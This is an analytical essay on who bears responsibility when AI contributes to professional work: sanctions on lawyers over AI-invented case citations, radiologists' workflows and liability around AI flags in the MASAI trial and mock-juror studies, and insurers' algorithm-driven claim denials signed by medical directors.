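The opening brief cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". Mike Sethi reviewed and signed the brief but read none of the cited cases. The government's lawyers answered it without noticing anything wrong. Sethi's colleague William Rounds found the two invented citations while preparing for the oral hearing. By then at least three sets of people had handled the brief, and each could assume that someone else had checked the citations.

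Sethi then told the court that the names were typographical errors for two real cases, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Neither case supported his argument. At the hearing, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, and a few minutes later conceded that the brief's writer might have. The judges inferred that the two lawyers had looked for the most similar real case names in order to hide where the false ones came from.

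The court said explicitly that it was not punishing anyone for using AI. A lawyer breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", and it generally makes no difference whether software or the lawyer made up a false citation. By signing, lawyers attest that they have reviewed the document and are responsible for its accuracy. The firm's ban on AI was irrelevant, and so was Sethi's ignorance that a subordinate had broken it. Sethi and Rounds had told the court that they did "not normally vet citations" in the graduates' drafts, which the judges called "an extraordinary confession".

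This is much stricter than *Mazur*, where sampling the files may be enough for routine claims. In the Ninth Circuit, lawyers must personally read every authority in a brief they file. The difference makes some sense, because a brief cites a few dozen cases at most, while a debt-recovery firm may issue thousands of claims. The judges also came close to addressing the question that *Mazur* left open about purely nominal control. They wrote that since Sethi and Rounds had not read the cases, the lawyers could not have "merged" the graduates' work into their own, and the firm's system of delegation may have amounted to unauthorised practice of law.

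The court fined both men $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. They had to send the order to their clients, their opponents and the presiding judges in all their pending cases. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must declare under penalty of perjury whether AI was used in a filing and that the signer has reviewed it. The judges said the sanctions were severe because of the repeated lack of candour, and that an honest first correction might have led to lighter ones. They had already ruled for the asylum seekers in November 2025, so the clients did not lose their appeal because of the false citations.

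### Corrections that left the errors in place

As of 12 October 2026, the largest sum in Charlotin's database for an American case involving a lawyer came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in the federal court in Oregon. Vaquill, which sells legal data, puts the total at $110,204.38, across orders in December 2025 and March 2026. The database combines penalties with awards of the other side's legal fees, so the total is not necessarily all fines. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases from their filing but left in the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support, which the court called a cover-up.

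A lawyer in Delaware did something similar in *Leiske v. Kidd*, though he was more honest at first. Opponents pointed out fabricated quotations in his brief. The next day, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), he acknowledged revising the brief with generative AI without verifying its citations. But he still had not read the decisions, and his corrected version removed the quotation marks while keeping the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

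### The English position

In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In one, a barrister's written case for a homeless client cited five decisions that did not exist. In the other, the solicitor had relied on the client's own research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited were invented. Dame Victoria Sharp, sitting with Mr Justice Johnson, held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. She compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for the work of a trainee.

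The court based this on lawyers' professional duties, including their duty to the court, which apply whether or not a lawyer has signed the document. It listed its powers, which range from public rebuke and costs orders to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them, and referred the lawyers to their regulators. Another judge had already ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

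Errors have continued since. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases across the United Kingdom by October.

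A senior prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, also cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. It came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A lawyer can therefore get an AI-generated citation without choosing to use an AI tool, so a ban like the one at Sethi Law Group will not reliably prevent this. Checking the citation would have caught the error in either case.

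### Several lawyers and one filing

When more than one lawyer handles a brief, courts have to decide who is to blame for its errors. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, the lawyer in the district with whom lawyers from elsewhere usually have to work. He said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

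Local counsel comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone, since he is there partly because the court wants a lawyer it can hold to account, and the others may leave him no time to check the filing. He did, however, have the important power to refuse to file. The magistrate judge seems to have taken both facts into account by finding a breach but imposing no penalty on him. The duty therefore still applies to the next local lawyer, and the fines go to the people who had longer to check. His acceptance of responsibility may also have counted, so the order is weak authority for a general defence that counsel had too little time to check.

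Other courts have assigned responsibility differently. In the Mississippi case *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides cited invented cases. The judge removed all four lawyers and, as Steptoe reports, barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that a California judge fined Lenden Webb primarily for failing to supervise a colleague who had submitted fabricated citations. Fines on that basis appear to be rare. In *Lnu*, Rounds had not signed the briefs, but he received the same penalty as Sethi because of what he told the judges.

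Firms often fare better than their lawyers in these cases. The lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* led his firm's subcommittee on AI. According to Brinsa, the firm had adopted an AI policy and trained over 200 of its staff, and the court sanctioned only the lawyer, who had to pay $2,500 himself. In *Lnu* the firm's policy did not protect the men in charge. A policy may thus protect the organisation that writes it but not the person who signs the filing. That is reasonable if the firm also gives its lawyers time to read the cases. If it doesn't, the policy shifts the blame down to them, as Green describes.

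### The maker of the tool

None of these orders made the maker of an AI tool pay anything. In *Farris*, the judges named CoCounsel and warned lawyers about such products, but directed every measure at Howe. One reason is that Rule 11 applies to lawyers, firms and parties, and the company behind a research tool is normally none of these. A court would need another legal basis to make the company pay.

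A lawyer who has paid a sanction could try to recover it by suing the company that made the AI tool for breach of contract or misleading marketing. The company would reply that the lawyer had a duty to check the citations and that checking would have prevented the loss. The sums are also small. The median payment Charlotin records in American cases involving lawyers is $3,000, which would hardly cover the first stages of a lawsuit.

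It is often unclear which company to sue. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving a lawyer, of which only 117 name the tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. In *Fletcher*, the judges never established which product generated the false quotations.

Someone like State Farm's lawyer would have the best chance of a successful claim if the provider's own marketing had led her to think that the software checked citations. Charlotin has traced what legal technology companies said about hallucinations over time, and beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarises his finding that most of the main companies overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

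There is a good argument for leaving most of the cost of invented citations with the lawyer who signs the filing. Htin wants to move duties to developers because reviewers can't verify certain outputs, such as a tumour that only the software can detect. But a citation takes minutes to verify, and the lawyer can do it at the least expense. This argument covers only the errors a lawyer should have caught, and is no reason to excuse a company that tells customers they don't need to check.

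### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin began the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem in court. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The most detailed breakdown comes from Vaquill, which downloaded the database on 12 October, when it listed 2,184 cases.

| American entries, 12 October 2026 | Number |
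|---|---|
| All entries | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Cases involving a lawyer | 587 |
| Lawyer cases with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyer cases with a payment above $1 | 158 |
| Lawyer cases with a payment of $5,000 or more | 69 |

In all but a few of the 2,184 entries, a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. In the rest, it discussed an allegation without confirming it. Many of the decisions are warnings, and some involve people who are not lawyers, so the total is not the number of times courts have sanctioned lawyers.

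Nobody can turn the total into an error rate either. The count leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, and these are easy to miss. In *Lnu*, the government's lawyers missed two nonexistent cases. Calculating a rate also requires the number of filings that AI helped to write, which nobody knows. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides about 955 American cases by roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 and gets about 0.002%. That denominator includes many cases in which nobody used AI and perhaps some in which nobody filed a brief. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that the true number of errors is almost certainly higher.

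AI use has become so common that the number of errors could rise even if each filing became more reliable. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil suits they examined, which were filed this year in two California counties and excluded debt collection cases. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

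### Whether the penalties deter

Until recently, deterrence did not appear to be working. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and the 2026 count had reached 361 by early October. *Mata* was widely known in the profession by then. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

The number of new cases then seems to have started falling. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200. Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. Subtracting the four figures from the database's total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 719 when Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents*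 (2026) appeared in January. If the quarters go by the date of each decision, he added many of the pre-2026 cases after that. Rulings also lag behind filings, by about five months in *Fletcher*, so some of the change in lawyers' behaviour, or in their software, must date from early 2026 or before.

Charlotin himself mostly credits better models and tools. Fines of this size probably did little on their own. Suppose a brief cites 20 authorities and each takes ten minutes to check. At $300 an hour, that is $1,000 of a lawyer's time. If the only risk were a $3,000 fine, skipping the check would save money unless the chance of the fine exceeded one in three. The real chance is surely far smaller, since only about a quarter of the entries for lawyers who were caught record a payment.

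Suspension can cost a lawyer months of income, and an order that goes to every client may cost more. State regulators have started to act too. According to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*, the State Bar of California suspended one lawyer for a year, with all but 30 days stayed, and charged two others. But the severity of sanctions varies a good deal. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which one judge found "an astonishing number" of erroneous and hallucinated citations and wanted sanctions, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care. Kegler Brown, a law firm, finds that appeals courts agree on the duty to verify but disagree on how harshly to punish a breach.

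The decline may also partly reflect a shift toward errors that judges miss. The Ninth Circuit distinguishes fabrications, such as nonexistent cases, from inaccuracies, in which a real case does not support the claim. It considers inaccuracies potentially more dangerous in the long run because they take close reading to find and some look like ordinary bad argument. A lawyer who only confirms that each case exists will miss them, and a busy court may too.

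Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could help to separate the effect of discipline from that of better software. The two groups use many of the same models, but only lawyers can lose a licence. If discipline explains the decline, entries involving lawyers should fall faster than those involving self-represented people. If better models explain it, both should fall at a similar rate. Charlotin's database already records the date and the type of party for nearly every case.

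## Radiologists who read scans with AI

Hospitals use AI systems to flag brain bleeds, lung nodules and possible breast tumours on scans, but a radiologist still signs the report. While a lawyer can check a citation against the published decision in minutes, a radiologist who doubts the system's reading usually has only the same scan to check it against, and may not find out which reading was right until a biopsy, a later scan or a lawsuit. How much control the radiologist has over the signed report depends largely on when they see the system's output and how hard it is to disagree with it.

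### The order of reading

In the quickest workflow, the software analyses the scan first and the radiologist reads it once, with the flag or score on the screen. A hospital can use the flags to move urgent scans to the front of the queue. But the radiologist never forms an opinion before seeing the software's result, so nobody can tell afterwards whether they would have reached the same conclusion alone. A mark on one part of the image may also draw attention away from other parts, and a clean result may lead the radiologist to stop searching sooner.

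In a slower workflow, the radiologist reads the scan and reaches a conclusion before seeing the AI output, then looks at the scan again. If the hospital saves the first conclusion, its records, unlike a signed legal brief, show what the radiologist thought before the AI could influence them and whether they changed their mind.

Screening programmes can also use software earlier, to determine whether one or two radiologists will read a scan. The software then controls how much human attention each patient gets, even though it doesn't make a diagnosis.

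Hospitals do not always control whether radiologists read a scan before or after seeing the AI's output. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely for an American network, using a tool that flags bleeding. Several wrote that the AI output was sometimes late or missing when they dictated their report. When that happens, the radiologist can't choose the order.

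### The MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could identify which mammograms warranted a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or the usual two readings without AI.

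Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe MASAI's procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The program Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists knew the score from the start. If it was 8 or more, they first read the images without marks, then switched on marks over the suspicious areas. MASAI therefore mixed the workflows, since radiologists saw the score before their own reading and the marks after it.

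*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the trial's workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

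| | AI-supported reading | Two readings without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms did not rise significantly. The interval cancers mattered most, because removing so many second readings could have let more tumours through. Their rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. The result rules out a large increase in interval cancers but does not establish a decrease, so Lund University's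 headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", overstates it. Many interval cancers were also not missed at the previous screening. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only about 20% to 30% of them showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% (338 of 420 cancers) against 73.8%. But these percentages follow directly from the counts in the table. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, and only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years without screening. Some may have been dangerous tumours caught early, and others may never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which is reassuring about the second possibility. However,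 Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths.

### Who gets a second pair of eyes

A radiologist looked at every examination in MASAI, and the software never diagnosed cancer or ruled it out. But the software selected which women's examinations a second radiologist would also look at, and that can determine whether anyone notices a faint tumour.

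In the interim analysis, which covered the first 80,000 women, the software appears to have identified those most likely to have cancer. Only 2,875 women in the AI group, about 7%, scored 10, but they had 208 of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. The 36,815 women with lower scores had the other 36. However, these numbers include only detected cancers, and radiologists examined the highest-scoring scans most closely. If a single reader missed a tumour in a woman who scored 4, it would not be counted. The interval cancers are better evidence, because a missed tumour that grows will eventually appear among them whatever the woman's score.

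People also chose the cut-off between one reader and two. Among the 6,351 women who scored 8 or 9, single readers found 30 cancers. Giving all these women a second reading would have taken about a sixth of the 36,886 readings that the method had saved by then. Nobody knows how many more cancers this would have found, and saving the readings may well have been right. But when a single reader misses a tumour in this group, the report carries only that reader's name, although someone else decided that only one person would read the scan. The people who set the cut-off should have to explain it, just as the radiologist has to explain the reading.

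Lång and colleagues also meant the score to influence radiologists' judgment, writing that they wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a woman's risk was low, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high. For the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, they told radiologists to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

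The radiologists still used their own judgement under this instruction. They recalled 189 (39%) of the 490 women in this top group, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. They did not recall the other 301, an override rate of 61%. Lång and colleagues think false alarms stayed steady partly because radiologists made the final decision.

They also warn that radiologists may rely on the software too much once studies have shown it to be safe, which could weaken the checking that contributed to the trial's success. The readers in MASAI were unusually well placed to avoid over-relying on the software, because 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging and all of them worked at one centre with one make of machine. Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University, and some will have less experienced readers.

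Radiologists have little time for each scan, with or without AI. To estimate how much time AI saved, Lång and colleagues assumed that a radiologist reads 50 screening examinations an hour, or one every 72 seconds. At that speed, the interim saving was about 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result, and the software acted as a third reader. If its score exceeded a set level, the examination went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design keeps the software from biasing the first two readings, but it adds to the radiologists' work, which the software is supposed to reduce. The trial also tested replacing one of the two radiologists with the software. *Ten Years of Artificial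 Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, reports that one radiologist with the software found about as many cancers as two radiologists did.

### Marks without reasons

The software in MASAI marked suspicious spots but did not explain its marks or scores, so the radiologist had to examine each spot and decide, like Wood and Rebera's security guard looking for a weapon. This works well for a visible mass, but less well when the radiologist sees nothing at the marked spot, because it may be a false alarm or a tumour too faint for them to recognise.

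Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina did fieldwork with radiologists in a large American hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). Three departments there used AI tools, for breast cancer, lung cancer and the estimation of bone age. The tools often contradicted a radiologist's first judgement without giving reasons, which made radiologists in all three departments less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly used the AI results in their final judgements, and they put effort into working out how the tool's finding related to what they knew themselves. In the other two departments, the tools had little effect on the final decision.

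Those tools are now several generations old, but the 2026 survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues found a similar pattern. About half of the 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI output when it agreed with them. Only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, and the AI can't correct a radiologist who trusts it only when it agrees.

They had some reason for their distrust. Fewer than one in five thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and many blamed calcium deposits or image flaws. Even a good tool will raise mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and the software flags 90% of the bleeds and 5% of the normal scans. It will raise 18 true alarms and 49 false ones. A radiologist who finds that almost three in four alarms are false may learn to dismiss the true ones too.

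Respondents asked for more precise marking, among other improvements. A tighter outline around the suspected bleed would give the radiologist something to check quickly, unlike an explanation in words.

Four of the 65 admitted that they looked less carefully at a scan after the software had cleared it. The true number may be higher, because people are poor judges of their own attention. Sánchez reviews experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI suggestion was wrong or the software missed a cancer, but treats the results as tentative because they come from single studies or simulated reading. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with how rarely radiologists trust a machine over their own judgement. Radiologists may resist an output that contradicts an opinion they have already formed, but not one they see before forming an opinion. If so, whether they read the scan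 before or after seeing the output matters for accuracy as well as for the record.

### A missed bleed before mock jurors

In the United States, a radiologist who wrongly dismisses an AI flag may have to defend that decision to a jury. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, published an experiment on this with Grayson Baird and other colleagues in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. They recruited 1,334 people to act as jurors; 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 about one who had missed a cancer. Each juror then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

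The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. In one version, the radiologist used no AI. In the others, the software had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some participants also learned its error rate. If the software had missed the abnormality, they learned that 1% of the scans it clears contain the abnormality (its false omission rate). If it had found the abnormality, they learned that 50% of the scans it flags do not contain it (its false discovery rate). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for every version.

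| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% error rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, 50% error rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the software had found the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher than when the radiologist had worked without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* quotes Bernstein calling this an "AI penalty". When the software had made the same mistake as the radiologist, jurors were about as severe as when there was no AI, but they were more lenient if they also heard how rarely the software failed.

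In the bleed case, disclosing the error rates lowered the share siding with the patient by 16 percentage points when the software had missed the bleed and by 24 points when it had found it. In the cancer case, the reductions were about 7 and 6 points, which could easily be due to chance, since each version had roughly 136 readers.

According to Bernstein, people tend to think "AI is magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure, which makes the software look very good. Jurors given the 1% figure may instead have reasoned that if such an accurate system missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see.

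A patient's lawyer could also easily challenge the effect of the 50% figure, which jurors may have heard as "no better than a coin toss". If 5% of all scans show a bleed and half of the flagged ones do, a flagged scan is ten times as likely to show a bleed as the average scan, which is a strong reason to look again. The figure helps a radiologist more if they took the flag seriously and still saw nothing than if they ignored it.

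### One reading or two

The follow-up experiment used the same bleed case but changed the order of reading. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an early version of an article published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, describes a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The software correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and makes bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

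Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions. In the first, the radiologist looked at the scan once, with the AI result already available, and 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. In the second, the radiologist read the scan without AI, saw the flag and read it again, and 52.9% sided with the patient. The lower figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, though the two experiments used different participants.

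In the second version, the radiologist missed the same bleed twice, but jurors blamed that radiologist less. They seem to have judged how careful the procedure was rather than how accurate the reading was, though the experiment did not investigate their reasons. It also changed two things at once, since the radiologist in the second version read the scan twice and did the first reading without AI. A third version, with both readings done after seeing the AI's flag, would have shown whether jurors cared about the extra reading or about the one done without AI.

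Nobody yet knows whether reading a scan twice, before and after seeing the software's result, would protect a radiologist when the software misses an abnormality, according to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal. The record of the first reading could even hurt the radiologist. Suppose a radiologist suspects a bleed but drops the suspicion because the software has wrongly cleared the scan. The hospital's file would then show that the radiologist was right before seeing the software's result.

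A hospital that treats these results only as legal advice might require radiologists to read each scan before seeing the AI output. On a busy shift, radiologists could end up just pressing a button to reveal the AI's flag, and the file would then record a first reading that hardly took place. The rule would protect the doctor in front of a jury, but it would help the patient only if the radiologist had actually read the scan first.

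### Laypeople and doctors judge a chemotherapy dose

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked about AI advice on treatment rather than missed findings. They also included doctors among the people making the judgments, because German courts usually rely on a court-appointed medical expert, whereas American courts leave the decision to a lay jury.

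Every participant read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. In a 2 by 2 design, the hospital's AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. A doctor who rejected standard advice gave a nonstandard dose, and one who rejected nonstandard advice gave the standard dose, so the mean ratings are easiest to compare by the dose Ella received.

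| What the doctor did | US laypeople (1,202) | German laypeople (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against AI advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against AI advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The article prints one of the physicians' means as 60.07, an obvious misprint for 6.07 on a scale that ends at 7.

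American participants rated a doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI system had advised the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose that was, and 0.29 points higher when the dose was standard, whether or not the AI had advised it. A doctor who rejected standard advice got neither increase and received the lowest rating. When the advice was nonstandard, the doctor could get only one of these increases, so accepting and rejecting the advice received about equal ratings. The American results repeat those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an experiment that Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer ran in March 2020.

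German physicians and laypeople differed from the Americans and from each other. The physicians were more lenient overall. When the AI had advised a nonstandard dose, they rated it as highly as a standard dose, and much higher than a nonstandard dose the AI had not advised. AI support barely raised the laypeople's ratings of a nonstandard dose. An expert appointed by a German court might therefore excuse a doctor whom the patient's family would not.

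Tacconelli and colleagues call the ratings for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice "statistically equivalent", but their test allowed a wide margin. It counted two ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points among the Americans. The study's main finding, the penalty for rejecting standard advice, was smaller than that margin, at 0.71 points. It is safer to conclude that any difference for nonstandard advice was small in these groups, and this is least certain for the physicians, the smallest group.

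The study has other limits. It used one invented case about chemotherapy, so its results may not apply to a radiologist with a minute to read a scan. The physicians came from four university hospitals and may have had less experience than real court experts. The case always ended in harm, so the ratings do not show how often following the AI would lead to harm. Every average rating was above the middle of the scale, so even the lowest-rated decision seemed more reasonable than not.

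### The price of overriding

There are good reasons to judge a doctor more strictly for ignoring a correct warning. Under the Learned Hand formula, a flag strengthens the case for a second look, because a bleed is more likely when the AI has flagged one and rechecking the marked spot takes very little time. A radiologist who skips that check has a weaker defence than one who had no warning.

Jurors judge a radiologist's decision to dismiss an AI flag when they already know that the flag was right. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed long before modern AI that it is hard to convince jurors to excuse a miss once someone has pointed the abnormality out to them. A correct flag makes the miss even harder to excuse, because the AI had pointed the abnormality out to the radiologist too. The many false flags that the same radiologist rightly dismissed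 never reach a courtroom, because those patients have nothing to sue over.

The file may also preserve the disagreement. The article *Radiologist burnout* mentions that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images. Such a record can be unfair to the radiologist if the AI output arrived after they signed the report. One respondent in the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues feared that the tool could "frame" them.

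Legal risk therefore discourages radiologists from overriding the software mainly when it has flagged a scan. A radiologist who orders another test after the software has cleared a scan is unlikely to be sued for it, but one who clears a flagged scan takes a personal risk. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Baird's warning to such a radiologist: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The safe response is to order more tests, which patients then have to go through and whoever covers their care has to pay for.

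It is less clear how far radiologists act on this. In the same survey, about a third said they felt legally vulnerable when they overrode an AI recommendation, and a slightly smaller share said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. The survey covered a single network and did not check what respondents did with actual scans. *Radiologist burnout* cites an earlier survey of the European Society of Radiology in which 41% said the radiologist alone should answer for a harmful AI result, and another 41% wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share responsibility. In MASAI, where AI scores were visible at every reading, false alarms hardly rose, but the trial's radiologists worked in Sweden and did not face American juries.

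Hospitals could reduce the pressure by measuring how often the software is wrong on their own patients. Error rates depend on how common the condition is, so the manufacturer's figure may not match the hospital's. A radiologist with a local figure can decide how seriously to take a flag, and can show a jury that dismissing one was reasonable. But the hospital would also have to face the result if the tool proved not worth using.

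### Mock verdicts and real ones

The participants in these experiments judged short written cases, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together. Bernstein's participants answered a question about the duty of care, but a patient who wins on that point must still prove the mistake caused the injury. In Tacconelli's experiment, the instructions said causation was not in dispute. A figure like 74.7% therefore does not measure a radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit. The comparisons between versions are more reliable than the percentages, because the participants in each experiment faced the same simplifications.

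There are few actual rulings to compare these results with. Most malpractice cases settle outside the public record, as Penn State notes, and the rest can take years. Tacconelli and colleagues used invented cases because there were not yet enough real negligence cases about medical AI to study. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a court would find a radiologist negligent for dismissing a correct AI flag. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review covering the UK and Ireland, observed that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable, although patients may also have claims under product liability law.

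Ordinary radiology lawsuits show how much a diagnostic error can cost. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years. Diagnostic errors featured in 71.3% of claims against radiologists, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Radiology payments since 2010 averaged about $344,000, more than 100 times the median that American lawyers in Charlotin's database had to pay over invented citations.

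Because so much money is involved, the mock verdicts could change practice before any court rules. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the 2026 experiment, suggests that hospitals could use such results in deciding whether to buy an AI product, what workflow to require, or whether to settle a claim. A hospital whose lawyers expect jurors to punish a radiologist who ignored a flag may offer more to settle, and may tell its radiologists to follow up every flag. The radiologists would then lose much of their freedom to override the software, even though no judge had considered whether they were right to override it.

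## Health insurers' denials signed by doctors

The doctors who sign denials for American health insurers, known as medical directors, may see only a list of claims, whereas a radiologist who doubts the software can look at the scan. Insurers employ medical directors partly because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons.

Traditionally, a nurse screens the claim and a medical director decides whether to deny it. Software can now do the screening by comparing billing codes or predicting how much care a patient will need. After a denial, the patient can ask the insurer to reconsider, and another of its doctors usually reviews the case. If that fails, the patient can often appeal to a reviewer outside the company.

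A patient whose insurer denies coverage after treatment is left with a bill, while one denied coverage before or during treatment has to pay for the care or go without it.

Few patients appeal denials. In 2021, insurers issued more than 49 million denials and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to federal data reported by PBS. Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits, mostly to older people. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that in 2023 these plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval, patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

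### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum investigated a system that the insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. The system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), uses a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts each test or treatment. If a claim pairs a test or treatment with an illness not listed for it, the software marks the claim for denial. A medical director then signs the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

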